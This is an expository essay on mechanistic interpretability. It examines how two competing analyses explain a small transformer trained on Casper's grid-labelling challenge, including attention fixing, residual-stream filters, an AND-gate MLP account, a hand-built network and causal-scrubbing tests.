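Pearce and colleagues present the experiment as a comparison with a known answer. That answer had been public for more than a year, so they didn't have to work out whether a "1"-shaped pattern was the whole rule or only part of it. Still, an image of the target in the weights is much easier to recognize than a V in a plot of activations, and a newcomer could plausibly have guessed the rule from that image. The method could not have solved Casper's original puzzle, because his network uses ReLUs, which rule out this decomposition.

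## How the transformer was explained without recovering its rule

The transformer's rule is a scoring program, which Casper published in his retrospective after the contest. The score starts at 0 and changes in four steps:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Compute x^1.5, drop everything after the decimal point and divide by 8. Call the remainder k, and add k − 5.
4. If x + y < 133 and the score is now below −3, add 5.5.

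The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. Casper wrote the first condition in step 4 as y < p − x + 20, with p = 113. Although 113 is familiar from work on modular addition, the rule involves no addition modulo 113.

The first three steps fit into one formula, in which a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false:

z = 3·[x² < 200√y] − 2·[y² < 600√x] + k − 5

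where k = int(x^1.5) mod 8. The result is always a whole number from −7 to 5. Step 4 makes a difference only when z is −4 or −5, because −6 and −7 are still negative after the addition of 5.5. So the label is 1 if z ≥ 0, or if z is −4 or −5 and x + y < 133. This makes the rule rather odd. Scores of −1, −2 and −3 always give label 0, while the lower scores of −4 and −5 can give label 1.

In the row x = 16, x^1.5 is 64, which is divisible by 8, so k = 0 and step 3 contributes −5. The first inequality, 256 < 200√y, holds from y = 2 upward. The second, y² < 2400, holds up to y = 48. The sum x + y is below 133 throughout the row.

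| y | First inequality | Second inequality | z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | false | true | −7 | 0 |
| 2 to 48 | true | true | −4 | 1 |
| 49 to 112 | true | false | −2 | 0 |

### What the rule looks like on the grid

The boundaries of the three inequalities on the grid of pairs are two curves, y = x⁴/40,000 and y = 24.5·x^¼, and a straight line, y = 133 − x. The number k depends only on x and determines which of these boundaries matter in a given row.

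This is easiest to see from x = 47 upward, where x² is too large for the first inequality ever to hold. Each row then follows one of these patterns:

| k | Labels as y increases |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0, then 1, then 0 (up to x = 62); all 0 from x = 64 |
| 2 or 3 | 1, then 0 |
| 4 | all 0 |
| 5 or 6 | 0, then 1 |
| 7 | all 1 |

Neighboring rows usually have very different values of k. From x = 47 to x = 52 the values are 2, 4, 7, 1, 4 and 6, which gives five different patterns in six rows. These jumps produce the irregular horizontal bars in Casper's picture. From x = 26 to x = 31, however, x^1.5 grows by about 8 from one row to the next and k stays at 4. Each of those six rows changes from 0 to 1 once, at cutoffs of 11.5, 13.5, 15.5, 17.5, 20.5 and 23.5, so part of the first curve is easy to see.

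Working through all 113 rows by hand gives 43 with a single label, 50 in which the label changes once and 20 in which it changes twice. About 57 percent of the pairs have label 0, so a program that always outputs 0 is about 57 percent accurate. This is the baseline for the percentages below.

### Fixing the attention

*Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* presents a tidy route to the explanation, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn say they found it by trial and error. In about 24 hours of work, they also studied the attention patterns, copied attention outputs from one input to another and ablated MLP neurons. They made little progress with these methods until they turned to the embeddings.

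They had first looked at where each of the eight attention heads attends, and saw no obvious pattern. So they removed the variation between inputs by replacing each head's attention weights with their average over the whole dataset. The modified network gave the same label as the original on 92.9 percent of pairs. Its accuracy was 92.7 percent, compared with 98.6 percent for the original. Goldstein independently obtained the same 92.9 percent in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*.

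The solvers found this surprisingly high and concluded that attention does not play a large role. But the two percentages also show that variation in the attention is useful. Fixing the attention changes about 900 labels, and each change either corrects a mistake or creates one. Since accuracy falls by 5.9 points, about 830 of the changes must create mistakes and about 80 must correct them.

Fixing attention makes the network much easier to analyze. The marker at the third position is always the same, so a head's raw score for the first position depends only on x, and its score for the second depends only on y. In the head, x and y interact only because the attention weights must add up to one. A higher score for y lowers the weight on x, so how much information arrives from x depends on y. Fixing the weights removes this interaction.

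Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had described a milder version of the same technique in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They imagine running a network twice on one input, recording the attention weights the first time and holding them constant the second. This leaves the output unchanged, and in a network without MLPs it makes the scores a linear function of the tokens. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used one set of attention weights for all inputs. This gave them a single simple function for the whole grid, but that function describes a slightly different network.

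Freezing attention can also remove what a researcher wants to explain. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". With attention frozen, the analysis traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word and not another. This is less of a problem for Casper's transformer, which has only two informative positions and needs both for most of the grid.

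### A sum of two looked-up vectors

With attention fixed, the residual stream at the third position after attention, written r₁ earlier, is a sum of three terms:

r₁ = constant + W_A · x + W_B · y

In this formula, x and y stand for lists of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the chosen number. Multiplying W_A by x picks out one column of W_A, so W_A is a lookup table with one vector of 128 numbers for every possible x. W_B is the same kind of table for y. The constant covers everything that never changes, such as the marker's own embedding.

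Both tables come directly from the weights. Each head passes what it attends to through two matrices, W_V and W_O, before adding it to the residual stream. For each of the eight heads, the solvers multiplied the embedding table W_E by that head's two matrices, scaled the product by the head's average attention and added up the results:

W_A = Σₕ m(h, A) · W_E · W_V(h) · W_O(h)

W_B = Σₕ m(h, B) · W_E · W_V(h) · W_O(h)

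Here m(h, A) is the average attention of head h to the first position, and m(h, B) is its average attention to the second. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called the result an "extended embedding". Like the ordinary embedding, it gives each input number its own fixed vector, but this vector is the one that arrives at the third position, where the network produces its answer.

Such a sum could not describe the attention in the modular addition network, where Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads approximately compute the products of sines and cosines that the clock algorithm needs. In Casper's network with its attention fixed, the contributions of x and y can only be added together before they reach the MLP.

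### Two directions and an AND gate

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next ran PCA on r₁ and plotted its first two directions, coloring each point by the network's label. They were very surprised to find the two labels already well separated, so the MLP only had to draw a fairly simple boundary between them.

That boundary consists of two straight lines, each associated with one of two directions in the residual stream, which the solvers called α and β. A pair gets label 1 if r₁ lies far enough along both α and β, and label 0 otherwise, so the rule is an AND gate. With just these two directions and a threshold for each, the solvers reproduced 97.4 percent of the full network's labels and 97.9 percent of the labels from the version with fixed attention.

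The unembedding can't apply two thresholds on its own, because it can only draw one straight boundary. Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, fitted such a boundary to r₁ and found that it predicted only 85.2 percent of the network's labels. The label-1 region in the PCA plot is a corner between two lines, so a single line has to cut off part of the corner or include points from outside it. Goldstein was surprised that the figure was so low because the plot looked so clean.

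The MLP solves this problem, and in principle one neuron would be enough. Let a be the distance by which a point clears the α threshold, and b the distance by which it clears the β threshold, with negative numbers for points that fall short. Both are positive exactly when the smaller one is, and the smaller one is

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If a = 3 and b = 1, this gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the label is 1. If a = 3 and b = −2, it gives 3 − 5 = −2, so the label is 0. The first term is already in the residual stream, so the MLP only has to add the second, which is one neuron's activation with a negative weight.

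Casper's network only approximates this gate, using many of its 1,024 neurons. When the solvers ran PCA again after the MLP, a single straight line could separate the labels. In their animations, the bent boundary straightened as they added the MLP's output gradually or one neuron at a time. They described the step as "not particularly impressive for an MLP". They also tested the AND gate by swapping activations, which preserved most of the network's behavior.

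### From directions to filters

The solvers could now connect the two directions to the input numbers. For each x, they measured how far its vector in W_A points along α, which turns 128 numbers into one. Doing this for every x gives a list, u_α(x). The same calculation on W_B gives a list for y, v_α(y), and two more lists cover β. With attention fixed, the network's label is then approximately 1 when

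u_α(x) + v_α(y) > t_α and u_β(x) + v_β(y) > t_β

and 0 otherwise, where t_α and t_β are the two thresholds (with the constant part of r₁ absorbed into them). Each of these conditions is a filter. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn displayed each filter as a picture of the whole grid, first with its continuous values and then in black and white after applying the threshold. Where the two black-and-white pictures overlap, the predicted label is 1.

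The overlap matches 97.9 percent of the labels from the network with fixed attention. This figure must be the same as for the two directions, because with fixed attention the position along α is exactly a constant plus u_α(x) + v_α(y). The solvers attributed the remaining 2.1 percent to using only two PCA directions, and expected more directions to supply more filters.

Agreement with the full network is lower, at 91.5 percent, and most of the loss comes from fixing attention. If fixing attention and keeping only two directions caused errors on unrelated pairs, agreement would be about 91.1 percent, close to the measured figure. The AND gate describes the full network well, with 97.4 percent agreement, but the four lists account for the gate's inputs only when attention doesn't vary.

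Within one row, x is fixed, so a filter lets through every y whose value in the v list is above some level. Changing x moves that level up or down but doesn't change how the filter ranks the numbers from 0 to 112, so the rows differ only in where they cut off the same ranking.

Two such rankings are enough for almost the whole of Casper's rule. Suppose that one filter ranks y from low to high and the other from high to low. Together they can implement

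lower(x) < y < upper(x)

where lower(x) and upper(x) are two freely chosen cutoffs for each row. Row 16 needs cutoffs of 1.5 and 48.5. Row 30, which changes from 0 to 1 at 20.5, needs that number as its lower cutoff and anything above 112 as its upper one. A row that is all 0 needs a lower cutoff above 112. Only nine rows don't fit, because they have label 1 at both ends and label 0 in the middle. Row 44 is the worst, with 19 unavoidable mistakes, and the total for all nine is 41 mistakes in 12,769 pairs.

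So a pair of ideal filters could reach 99.7 percent accuracy on Casper's task, which is better than the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not propose this construction, and the filters they found are messier. But they did notice that v_β is mostly negative for low y and positive for high y, as one of the ideal filters requires. The construction also helps explain why training would settle on something like two filters and an AND gate. The network only needs to store a couple of numbers for each row, and it can store them in the embedding, which has a separate vector for every x.

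### How much the four lists store

The solvers concluded that the network had memorized much of its data in compressed form. Each list has 114 entries, one of them for the marker, which never appears as x or y. The remaining 4 × 113 = 452 numbers and two thresholds replace 12,769 labels.

The lists hold roughly 3,200 bits, a quarter of what the full table of labels requires. This counts about seven bits per number, enough to specify one position among 113, because a filter needs only the ranking of the y values and the place where each row cuts it. At the 32 bits a network usually uses for a number, the lists would take up more space than the labels, which are one bit each.

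Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wrote that the lists fit at least 91.5 percent of "the data". This figure measures how often the lists agree with the full network, which is wrong on 1.4 percent of pairs, so the lists' accuracy must be between 90.1 and 92.9 percent.

They also wrongly described the two filters as matrices of rank one. The filters' entries have the form u(x) + v(y), so any two rows differ by a constant, and such a matrix generally has rank two. In a rank-one matrix, the entries have the form u(x) · v(y), and the rows are multiples of one another. For example, if u and v both take the values 0 and 1, the sums form a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 2), neither of which is a multiple of the other. The error doesn't affect the count of four lists, but anyone who rebuilt the filters by multiplying the lists would get the wrong pictures.

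Elhage and colleagues had reached a similar kind of explanation for one-layer transformers without MLPs. They compared it to understanding a large database, with no "algorithmic mystery" left but far too much content for anyone to keep in mind. Four lists of 113 numbers are much smaller than the tables they described, which can have billions of entries. A person can plot all four lists on one page, but the plot does not provide a formula for the values.

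### Whether attention was only noise

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought the attention patterns probably held nothing of interest. They hypothesized that the varying attention slightly disturbs the mixture of the x and y vectors, and that during training the network memorized these disturbed vectors instead of the average ones. If so, a network trained with fixed attention from the start could probably do the task almost as well, but they did not train one.

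They tested the prediction that, if the variation is a small disturbance, fixing attention should cause mistakes mainly on pairs close to the threshold of at least one filter. They plotted the misclassified pairs and found them where they expected, but noted that this did not conclusively prove the hypothesis.

The test is weak because points near a threshold are the first to cross it under any moderate change, whether that change removes random noise or useful information. The roughly 830 new mistakes are compatible with either explanation. The plot supports the view that attention usually has a small effect, but it can't show that the effect is meaningless. Goldstein later argued that two of the eight heads carry information about y.

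The solvers suggested investigating further by writing the attention pattern as its average plus some fraction of the deviation from it, then working out how r₁ changes as the fraction increases from zero. They animated this change up to the full pattern, but did not think the analysis was worth more of their time.

### Why the solvers stopped looking for the rule

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the network had memorized the shapes in the picture without learning any equations. They thought it had mostly memorized its training pairs and filled in the rest by interpolation. If so, the weights do not contain Casper's program, so nobody could feasibly recover it from them.

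This rests mainly on their account of the mechanism. The network looks up a vector for x and another for y, adds them, and checks two thresholds. None of these steps squares a number, takes a root or computes a remainder.

The transformer got 97.27 percent of the held-out pairs right, but a rough calculation suggests that a network could do this without learning the rule. Suppose someone knows a random half of the labels and fills in each missing label by copying the nearest known one in the same row. This method can go wrong only around a cutoff, where it makes about two-thirds of a mistake on average. The grid has 90 cutoffs, so the method would make about 60 mistakes among some 6,400 missing labels, for an accuracy of about 99 percent. Copying neighbors would thus have beaten Casper's network without any knowledge of the formula. This doesn't prove that the network interpolates, but its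 held-out accuracy is no evidence that it does anything more.

The absence of visible arithmetic is a weaker argument. The modular addition network also looks up cosines in its embedding instead of calculating them, and Nanda and colleagues could identify the algorithm because the stored numbers followed recognizable waves. Similarly, a lookup table in Casper's transformer could contain values of x⁴/40,000 without the network ever computing x⁴. Whether the rule left a trace therefore depends on whether the numbers in the four lists follow recognizable curves. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted the lists and pointed out the broad trend in v_β, but they did not report trying to fit formulas to them.

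The two explanations still differ greatly in how well they fit. Nanda and colleagues expressed the matrix that maps neurons to output scores as ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's size. Removing what their theory leaves out improved the network, while simplifying Casper's transformer to two filters changes its label for 8.5 percent of pairs. The addition network seems to have been approximating the clock formula, whereas the two filters look more like an approximation of whatever Casper's network does.

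The network also could not have picked up some parts of Casper's program, because it learned only from labels. For example, the 5.5 in step 4 could be any number from 5 up to but not including 6 without changing any label. This hardly matters, since a solver could pick any of these values and still have an equivalent program.

The number k is a more serious obstacle. From x = 64 upward, a row is all 0 if k is 0, 1 or 4. Values of 2 and 3 give the same pattern as each other, as do 5 and 6. Even someone with every correct label could only partly determine k in these rows, and would have to guess from a jumbled sequence of patterns that it came from x^1.5 and a remainder after division by 8. The network had half of those labels and did not need the formula, because it could store each row's pattern separately.

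## A second account of the same transformer

Casper had concluded that his transformer labels points by interpolating from nearby ones, without developing "an interesting, coherent internal algorithm". In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Rick Goldstein argued that the network had learned such an algorithm. He thought it was an orderly procedure that stores a separate pattern for every row, and that attention contributes to it. Goldstein already had Casper's program, so his analysis doesn't show whether anyone could have found that program from the network.

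### Six patterns for 113 rows

The label changes at most twice along a row, so each row follows one of six possible patterns: all 0, all 1, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, 0-1-0 or 1-0-1. A program that stores each row's pattern and cutoffs reproduces the whole grid. For row 111 it stores "all 0" and can ignore y, and for row 30 it stores "0 then 1" and the cutoff 20.5. These patterns are visible in the picture Casper published, even without his formula.

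Goldstein proposed that the network approximates this procedure by "painting" parts of rows. Some MLP neurons push a whole row toward label 1. Others push only the right-hand part (the high values of y) toward either 1 or 0, and others push only the left-hand part toward 0. A 0-1-0 row, for example, needs a push toward 1 along its whole length and stronger pushes toward 0 at both ends.

A ReLU neuron is well suited to this. In row 30, a neuron that computes ReLU(y − 20.5) outputs zero up to y = 20 and is active from 21 onward, and one that computes ReLU(20.5 − y) does the reverse. If the first pushes the output toward 1 and the second pushes it toward 0, the network labels the row correctly. Each neuron's activation, when nonzero, grows with distance from the cutoff, so the network's output should be least confident near the cutoff.

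### Four neurons out of 1,024

Goldstein reproduced the network's output on 98.7 percent of pairs using only four of its 1,024 neurons. He multiplied each neuron's activation at every pair by its weight toward the logit difference, which gave him a map of where the neuron pushes the label toward 1 and where toward 0. He then picked one neuron of each kind, added up the four maps and predicted label 1 wherever the sum was above zero. This calculation also left out the MLP's output bias and everything that reaches the unembedding without passing through the MLP.

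He also looked at how x and y each drive these neurons. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had traced every input number to its average effect on the residual stream, and Goldstein carried the calculation one matrix further, into the MLP. With attention fixed, the activation of neuron n is then

ReLU(uₙ(x) + vₙ(y) + cₙ)

where uₙ and vₙ are lists of 113 numbers and cₙ is a constant.

| Neuron | What it does to a row | Trend in its y list | Trend in its x list, for selected rows |
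|---|---|---|---|
| 877 | pushes the right-hand part toward 0 | roughly rising | roughly rising |
| 397 | pushes the left-hand part toward 0 | roughly falling | unclear |
| 632 | pushes the right-hand part toward 1 | roughly rising | roughly falling |
| 78 | pushes the whole row toward 1 | small and irregular | positive for all-1 rows, negative for all-0 rows |

The four neurons only approximate the rule. In some rows, neuron 397 keeps pushing toward 0 until the rule's second curve when it should stop at the first, and neuron 632 roughly cancels the excess. Goldstein called the results in rows with two cutoffs "quite a mess", though he thought rows 36 and 50 looked reasonable.

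Goldstein chose the four neurons deliberately, but that selection doesn't explain the agreement. There are about 45 billion ways to choose four neurons out of 1,024, so the choice is equivalent to about 35 yes-or-no decisions, while the match covers 12,769 labels. He also fitted no weights or thresholds of his own, since he used the network's weights and compared the sum with zero.

The four neurons and the solvers' AND gate both receive r₁, the residual stream after attention, from the unmodified network. The AND gate agrees with the network on 97.4 percent of pairs. Both figures therefore test only the last step of the computation, not how the network combined x and y to produce r₁.

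Other sets of four neurons would probably work as well. Goldstein sorted every neuron whose contribution ever exceeded 0.5 into groups and found that most groups had many similar members. A small fifth group pushes left-hand parts toward 1, and he guessed that it helps with the two-cutoff rows. He doesn't report how many sets he tried, how well the others did or what happens if only those four are removed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran this kind of check on groups of twelve neurons in three small language models. Overwriting a whole group usually changed the model's answer to a two-step question, and Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions whose answer changed, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. By analogy, Goldstein's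 four are best taken as examples of their groups, and nothing shows that the network depends on these particular neurons.

Knowing the rule matters more for the trends in the x lists. The full lists look jagged. Goldstein used the program to identify the rows where the rule has a particular kind of boundary, and he found the trends by highlighting only those rows. A trend among a few points selected from a jagged list is weak evidence.

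He did try a stricter test. If neuron 877 switches on along the rule's straight boundary, x + y = 133, then u(x) + v(133 − x) should be the same in every row that uses this boundary. The sum did vary less than u(x) alone, but it varied even less with 134 − x in place of 133 − x, and he wondered whether he was overfitting. The same test for neuron 632 and the curve y = x⁴/40,000 worked only "very roughly". A useful control would be to train a second network on a picture with the cutoffs shuffled among rows of the same pattern. If the same procedure found curves there too, they would be artifacts of the procedure.

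### Two attention heads

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected the variation in attention to be basically noise. Goldstein repeated their experiment but let selected heads vary as usual while fixing the others at their averages.

| Heads free to vary | Agreement with the full network |
|---|---|
| none | 92.9% |
| head 4 | 95.4% |
| head 2 | 97.1% |
| heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

None of the other six heads raises agreement by more than 0.4 points on its own. With heads 2 and 4 both free, about 140 labels change instead of about 900.

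Goldstein hypothesized that heads 2 and 4, especially head 2, bring a noisy value of y to the third position. Based on the position embeddings alone, all eight heads except head 2 favor x's position over y's. Heads 2 and 4 also tend to give y more attention as y increases, while the other heads' patterns look more jagged. When he held all the heads fixed, stray patches broke up the rows, and letting heads 2 and 4 vary again made the rows smoother.

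An attention weight can encode a number. If a head's weight on y rises with y, its output moves steadily away from x's vector and toward y's. The size of that movement indicates y, and holding the attention constant removes this signal.

The table alone is inconclusive, because Goldstein also observed that heads 2 and 4 vary more than the others. If that variation were noise that the later layers had adapted to, restoring the noisiest heads would also restore the most agreement. Replacing head 2's weights with a smooth function of y would test this directly. If agreement stayed near 97 percent, the head would be passing on the size of y, and if it fell back toward 93 percent, agreement would depend on the irregular part of the attention.

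Goldstein's other evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. His probes on r₁ identified x correctly 100 percent of the time and y 78 percent. He concluded that attention transmits x fully and y only partly. The result for x surprised him, but he found no bug in his code.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects earlier findings that probes can recover information from networks with random weights, and can detect information that a network encodes but never uses. With 128 dimensions and only 113 possible values, x might be fairly easy to recover from an untrained transformer too, so the probe results should be compared with results from one. The gap between the accuracies for x and y is more informative than either accuracy alone. But the 78 percent figure includes only exact matches, so a guess of 61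 for a true value of 60 is scored the same as a guess of 5. A "noisy value of y" should produce mostly near misses, and Goldstein doesn't report how large the misses were.

### A transformer built by hand

Two weeks before publishing this analysis, Goldstein used another Alignment Jam to test whether a one-layer transformer could run his procedure. He set every weight with a program, without any training, and the resulting transformer labels all 12,769 pairs correctly.

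The residual stream has 30 dimensions instead of 128. One holds y as a plain number, 26 hold values looked up from x, and three mark the positions. One attention head copies the x values to the third position and another copies y. In row 40, the label changes from 0 to 1 between y = 64 and y = 65, so the stored value is 64.5, and a neuron computes ReLU(y − 64.5).

The MLP has 26 neurons. Two handle the rows with a single label, and the other 24 are split equally among the rule's three inequalities. The eight for each inequality cover every combination of three choices: whether the neuron pushes toward 0 or 1, whether it acts to the left or right of the cutoff, and whether the stretch on that side runs to the edge of the grid or ends at another cutoff.

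Goldstein had overlooked the last choice, and his first version got some pairs wrong. Row 21 shows why. Its label is 1 from y = 5 to y = 52 and 0 on either side. To the right of 52.5, one neuron pushes toward 0 in proportion to y − 52.5, but the neuron that started pushing toward 1 at 4.5 is still active, in proportion to y − 4.5. The second number is always larger, so with equal weights the row would never return to 0. Goldstein's remedy was to give a weight of 1,000 to neurons whose stretch reaches the edge and a weight of 10 to the others. With his weights, row 21 works out as follows:

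| y | Total push toward 0 | Total push toward 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,500 | 525 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 480 | 1 |
| 53 | 500 | 485 | 0 |
| 100 | 47,500 | 955 | 0 |

Building the network exposed this gap in the hypothesis, which a description in words had hidden. But he calculated the stored cutoffs from Casper's program, not from the trained weights. The construction proves that a one-layer transformer can carry out the procedure. It doesn't show that training produced the same procedure, and matching every label can't show this either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that all learned to track with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The smallest group of units that reliably carried this information contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

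Goldstein compared his network's interior with the trained one. A single straight boundary drawn through r₁ predicts 85.2 percent of the trained network's labels. For his own network the figure was 75.5 percent, so he suspected that his embeddings didn't match the trained ones. He then changed the attention step to subtract y from some of the x values before the MLP, reversed the matching signs in the MLP, and got 84.0 percent. He considered this close enough, given that his network has far fewer dimensions, but the experiments left him slightly less confident in his hypothesis.

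Subtracting one coordinate from another is a linear change, which a linear probe can undo by adjusting its weights, so an ideally fitted probe should do no better on the second version than on the first. The jump from 75.5 to 84.0 percent probably comes from how the probe was fitted, for instance from its sensitivity to the scale of the coordinates. If so, he gave too much weight to the low first figure as evidence against his hypothesis and to the higher second one as evidence for it.

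### Why the mistakes lie near the cutoffs

Casper's one criticism of the first solution was that it didn't explain why the network makes its mistakes near the curved boundaries when it learned the irregular horizontal bars so well.

Goldstein answers that the network never learned to count exactly in y. His hand-built network stores y as y, but in the trained one the y lists rise or fall only roughly. If y = 19 has the effect that y = 22 should have, the network will mislabel it in row 30, where the cutoff is 20.5, but not in a row with a cutoff at 80, because 19 and 22 are both below 80. Disorder in y therefore causes mistakes only near cutoffs. It doesn't affect the bars, because a row that is all 0 or all 1 doesn't depend on y.

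He tested this by adding random noise to y in his hand-built network. The mistakes again appeared near the boundaries, and many resembled the trained network's, but one region looked different. He called the result a mixed bag. As with the solvers' plot of misclassified pairs, almost any small disturbance would have produced mistakes near the boundaries.

The training data suggest another reason, which neither Casper nor Goldstein gives. The training half contains about 56 pairs from each row. In an all-0 row, all 56 have the same label, so they all push the row's stored values the same way. Each x has its own vector, so the next row can easily be all 1. A bar is therefore easy to learn however abruptly it begins and ends. A cutoff is harder to learn exactly, because only the nearest training pairs on either side determine its exact position, and on average two unseen pairs lie between them.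 The data fix the cutoff exactly only when both adjacent pairs are in the training set, which is true about a quarter of the time.

On this view, the important difference between edges is whether they run along rows or cross them, not whether they curve. So mistakes should also appear along the rule's straight diagonal boundary. Goldstein does place the mistakes around all three inequalities, one of which defines that boundary.

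Missing data and disorder in y probably both contribute to the network's mistakes. Missing data can't explain all of them, because copying the nearest known label in each row would give about 60 mistakes, by the earlier estimate, and the network makes nearly 180, or about two for each of the grid's 90 cutoffs. Disorder in y is a good candidate for the rest. But disorder alone would presumably affect training and unseen pairs about equally, and by one commenter's measurements about 160 of the mistakes are on unseen pairs.

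Looking at the columns of the grid could distinguish these two explanations. Every row uses the same y lists, so if y = 50 has the effect of 53, the network should tend to mislabel y = 50 in every row with a cutoff just above 50. Mistakes from missing data should instead depend on which pairs Casper happened to leave out.

### Where the accounts conflict

Goldstein first thought that the account of the transformer in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* was missing some things and might even be mostly wrong. The image solution had convinced him after one paragraph. He also wrote that he couldn't be certain his own account of the transformer was even partly correct.

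However, the two accounts describe much the same arithmetic when attention is fixed. The solvers' filters compare u(x) + v(y) with a threshold, and Goldstein's neurons apply a ReLU to the same kind of sum. If v(y) rises or falls steadily, a filter has one cutoff per row, so it is also one of Goldstein's row-painters.

Two such filters can produce five of the six patterns but not 1-0-1, because the pairs that pass both form a single unbroken run. The nine rows with that pattern are 2, 5, 7, 9, 15, 19, 38, 39 and 44. Rows 38, 39 and 44 contain 31 of the 41 unavoidable mistakes counted earlier. In the other six rows, the first run of 1s is at most four pairs long.

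Goldstein's recipe for a 1-0-1 row is to push the whole row toward 1, push a right-hand part toward 0 at double strength, and push a shorter right-hand part back toward 1 at double strength. This works if each push has constant strength, because the totals are 1, then −1, then 1 again. But a ReLU neuron's push grows with distance past its cutoff, and two equally steep ramps in opposite directions add up to a constant, so the total would stop falling at the second cutoff and stay below zero. The final push toward 1 has to be steeper than the push toward 0, which training could easily produce.

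The three longer rows could therefore be a small test. If the network labels both ends of row 44 correctly, two steadily ordered filters can't be the whole mechanism. That result wouldn't refute Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. They never claimed their filters were steadily ordered, and they expected further directions in the residual stream to provide more filters.

The two accounts disagree about whether the variation in attention heads 2 and 4 carries information about y to the rest of the network or is a disturbance that the network learned to tolerate. Goldstein's measurements favor the first view but don't prove it.

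It is less clear whether the network has an algorithm or merely interpolates. In a later comment, Goldstein suggested that it could do both, using a coherent procedure to paint rows but placing the cutoffs by something like interpolation. That seems right, and it fits the pattern of mistakes. It also falls short of what he had hoped to find, since he had expected the lists to fit together "like puzzle pieces" into the rule's inequalities and found them less smooth than that.

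### One network, several explanations

A network's behavior may have more than one valid explanation, even for someone who can inspect all of its parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to read the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. When they repeated the experiment with other small networks, every one had more than one valid reading. Larger networks tended to have more, while networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer.

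XOR is easy to match because it has only four inputs, apart from noise. Casper's grid has 12,769, and neither account of his transformer is perfect, so they can still be ranked by agreement. But as with XOR, an explanation that passes a test may not be the only one that would pass.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By that standard, most of the disagreement about Casper's transformer disappears, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn simplified it to two directions in the residual stream and Goldstein simplified it to groups of neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that one circuit can have many interpretations, each at a different level of abstraction.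 The question about attention remains, because it concerns what the same two heads do.

Larger models have the same problem, though researchers disagree about how serious it is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits (small sets of connections that account for a behavior) from five language models. Every circuit was for copying a sequence, but the words ranged from common to rare. The circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable in function, so the differences came mainly from the extraction. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used one model and one task but varied the analyst's choices, such as the metric and the ablation method. The resulting descriptions differed in 73 percent of comparisons. The most common description located the behavior in the model's early layers and the second most common in its late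 layers, and these circuits were not interchangeable.

Casper's transformer is a milder case, because the two parties agreed on the measurements but interpreted them differently. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took the 92.9 percent as a reason to set attention aside, while Goldstein tried to account for the remaining 7.1 percent.

Such a disagreement has been resolved before. Two teams had given different explanations of small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example by performing one reordering of five objects after another. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed and used it to connect the two explanations. The hidden neurons in those networks also apply a ReLU to the sum of one term for the first input and one for the second.

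Wu and colleagues then turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. A better explanation gives a faster program or a higher guarantee. For networks trained on reorderings of five objects, the program based on their own explanation ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

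A similar program for Casper's transformer could save work wherever a y list rises or falls steadily, by checking only the pairs beside each cutoff. It would also need a bound on how far attention can shift the result, and neither account yet describes heads 2 and 4 precisely enough to provide one.

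## How the explanations were tested by intervention

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their explanations by changing activations inside the two networks and counting how many labels stayed the same. If a group of neurons detects the "1", replacing its activations should change the labels of pictures that resemble the "1" but not the labels of other pictures.

### Swapping what shouldn't matter

Their strictest test follows *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The researcher first states what each part of the network represents and which parts are irrelevant. For each part, two inputs belong to the same group if the quantity it represents has the same value for both. The researcher then runs the network on an input, but replaces each part's activation with its activation on a random input from the same group. Irrelevant parts can take theirs from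 any input. The algorithm works backward from the output and makes all the permitted swaps at once, so a single run can combine many inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood Research's own tests. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

A network that computes the AND of two bits is small enough to scrub by hand, because it has only four possible inputs. Suppose that it stores the first bit in activation a and the second in activation b, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Under this explanation, a can be replaced with its value on any input that has the same first bit, and b with its value on any input that has the same second bit. If one bit is 0, the other doesn't affect the output, so its activation can come from any input. For the input 00, either activation can become 1, but not both. None of these swaps changes the output.

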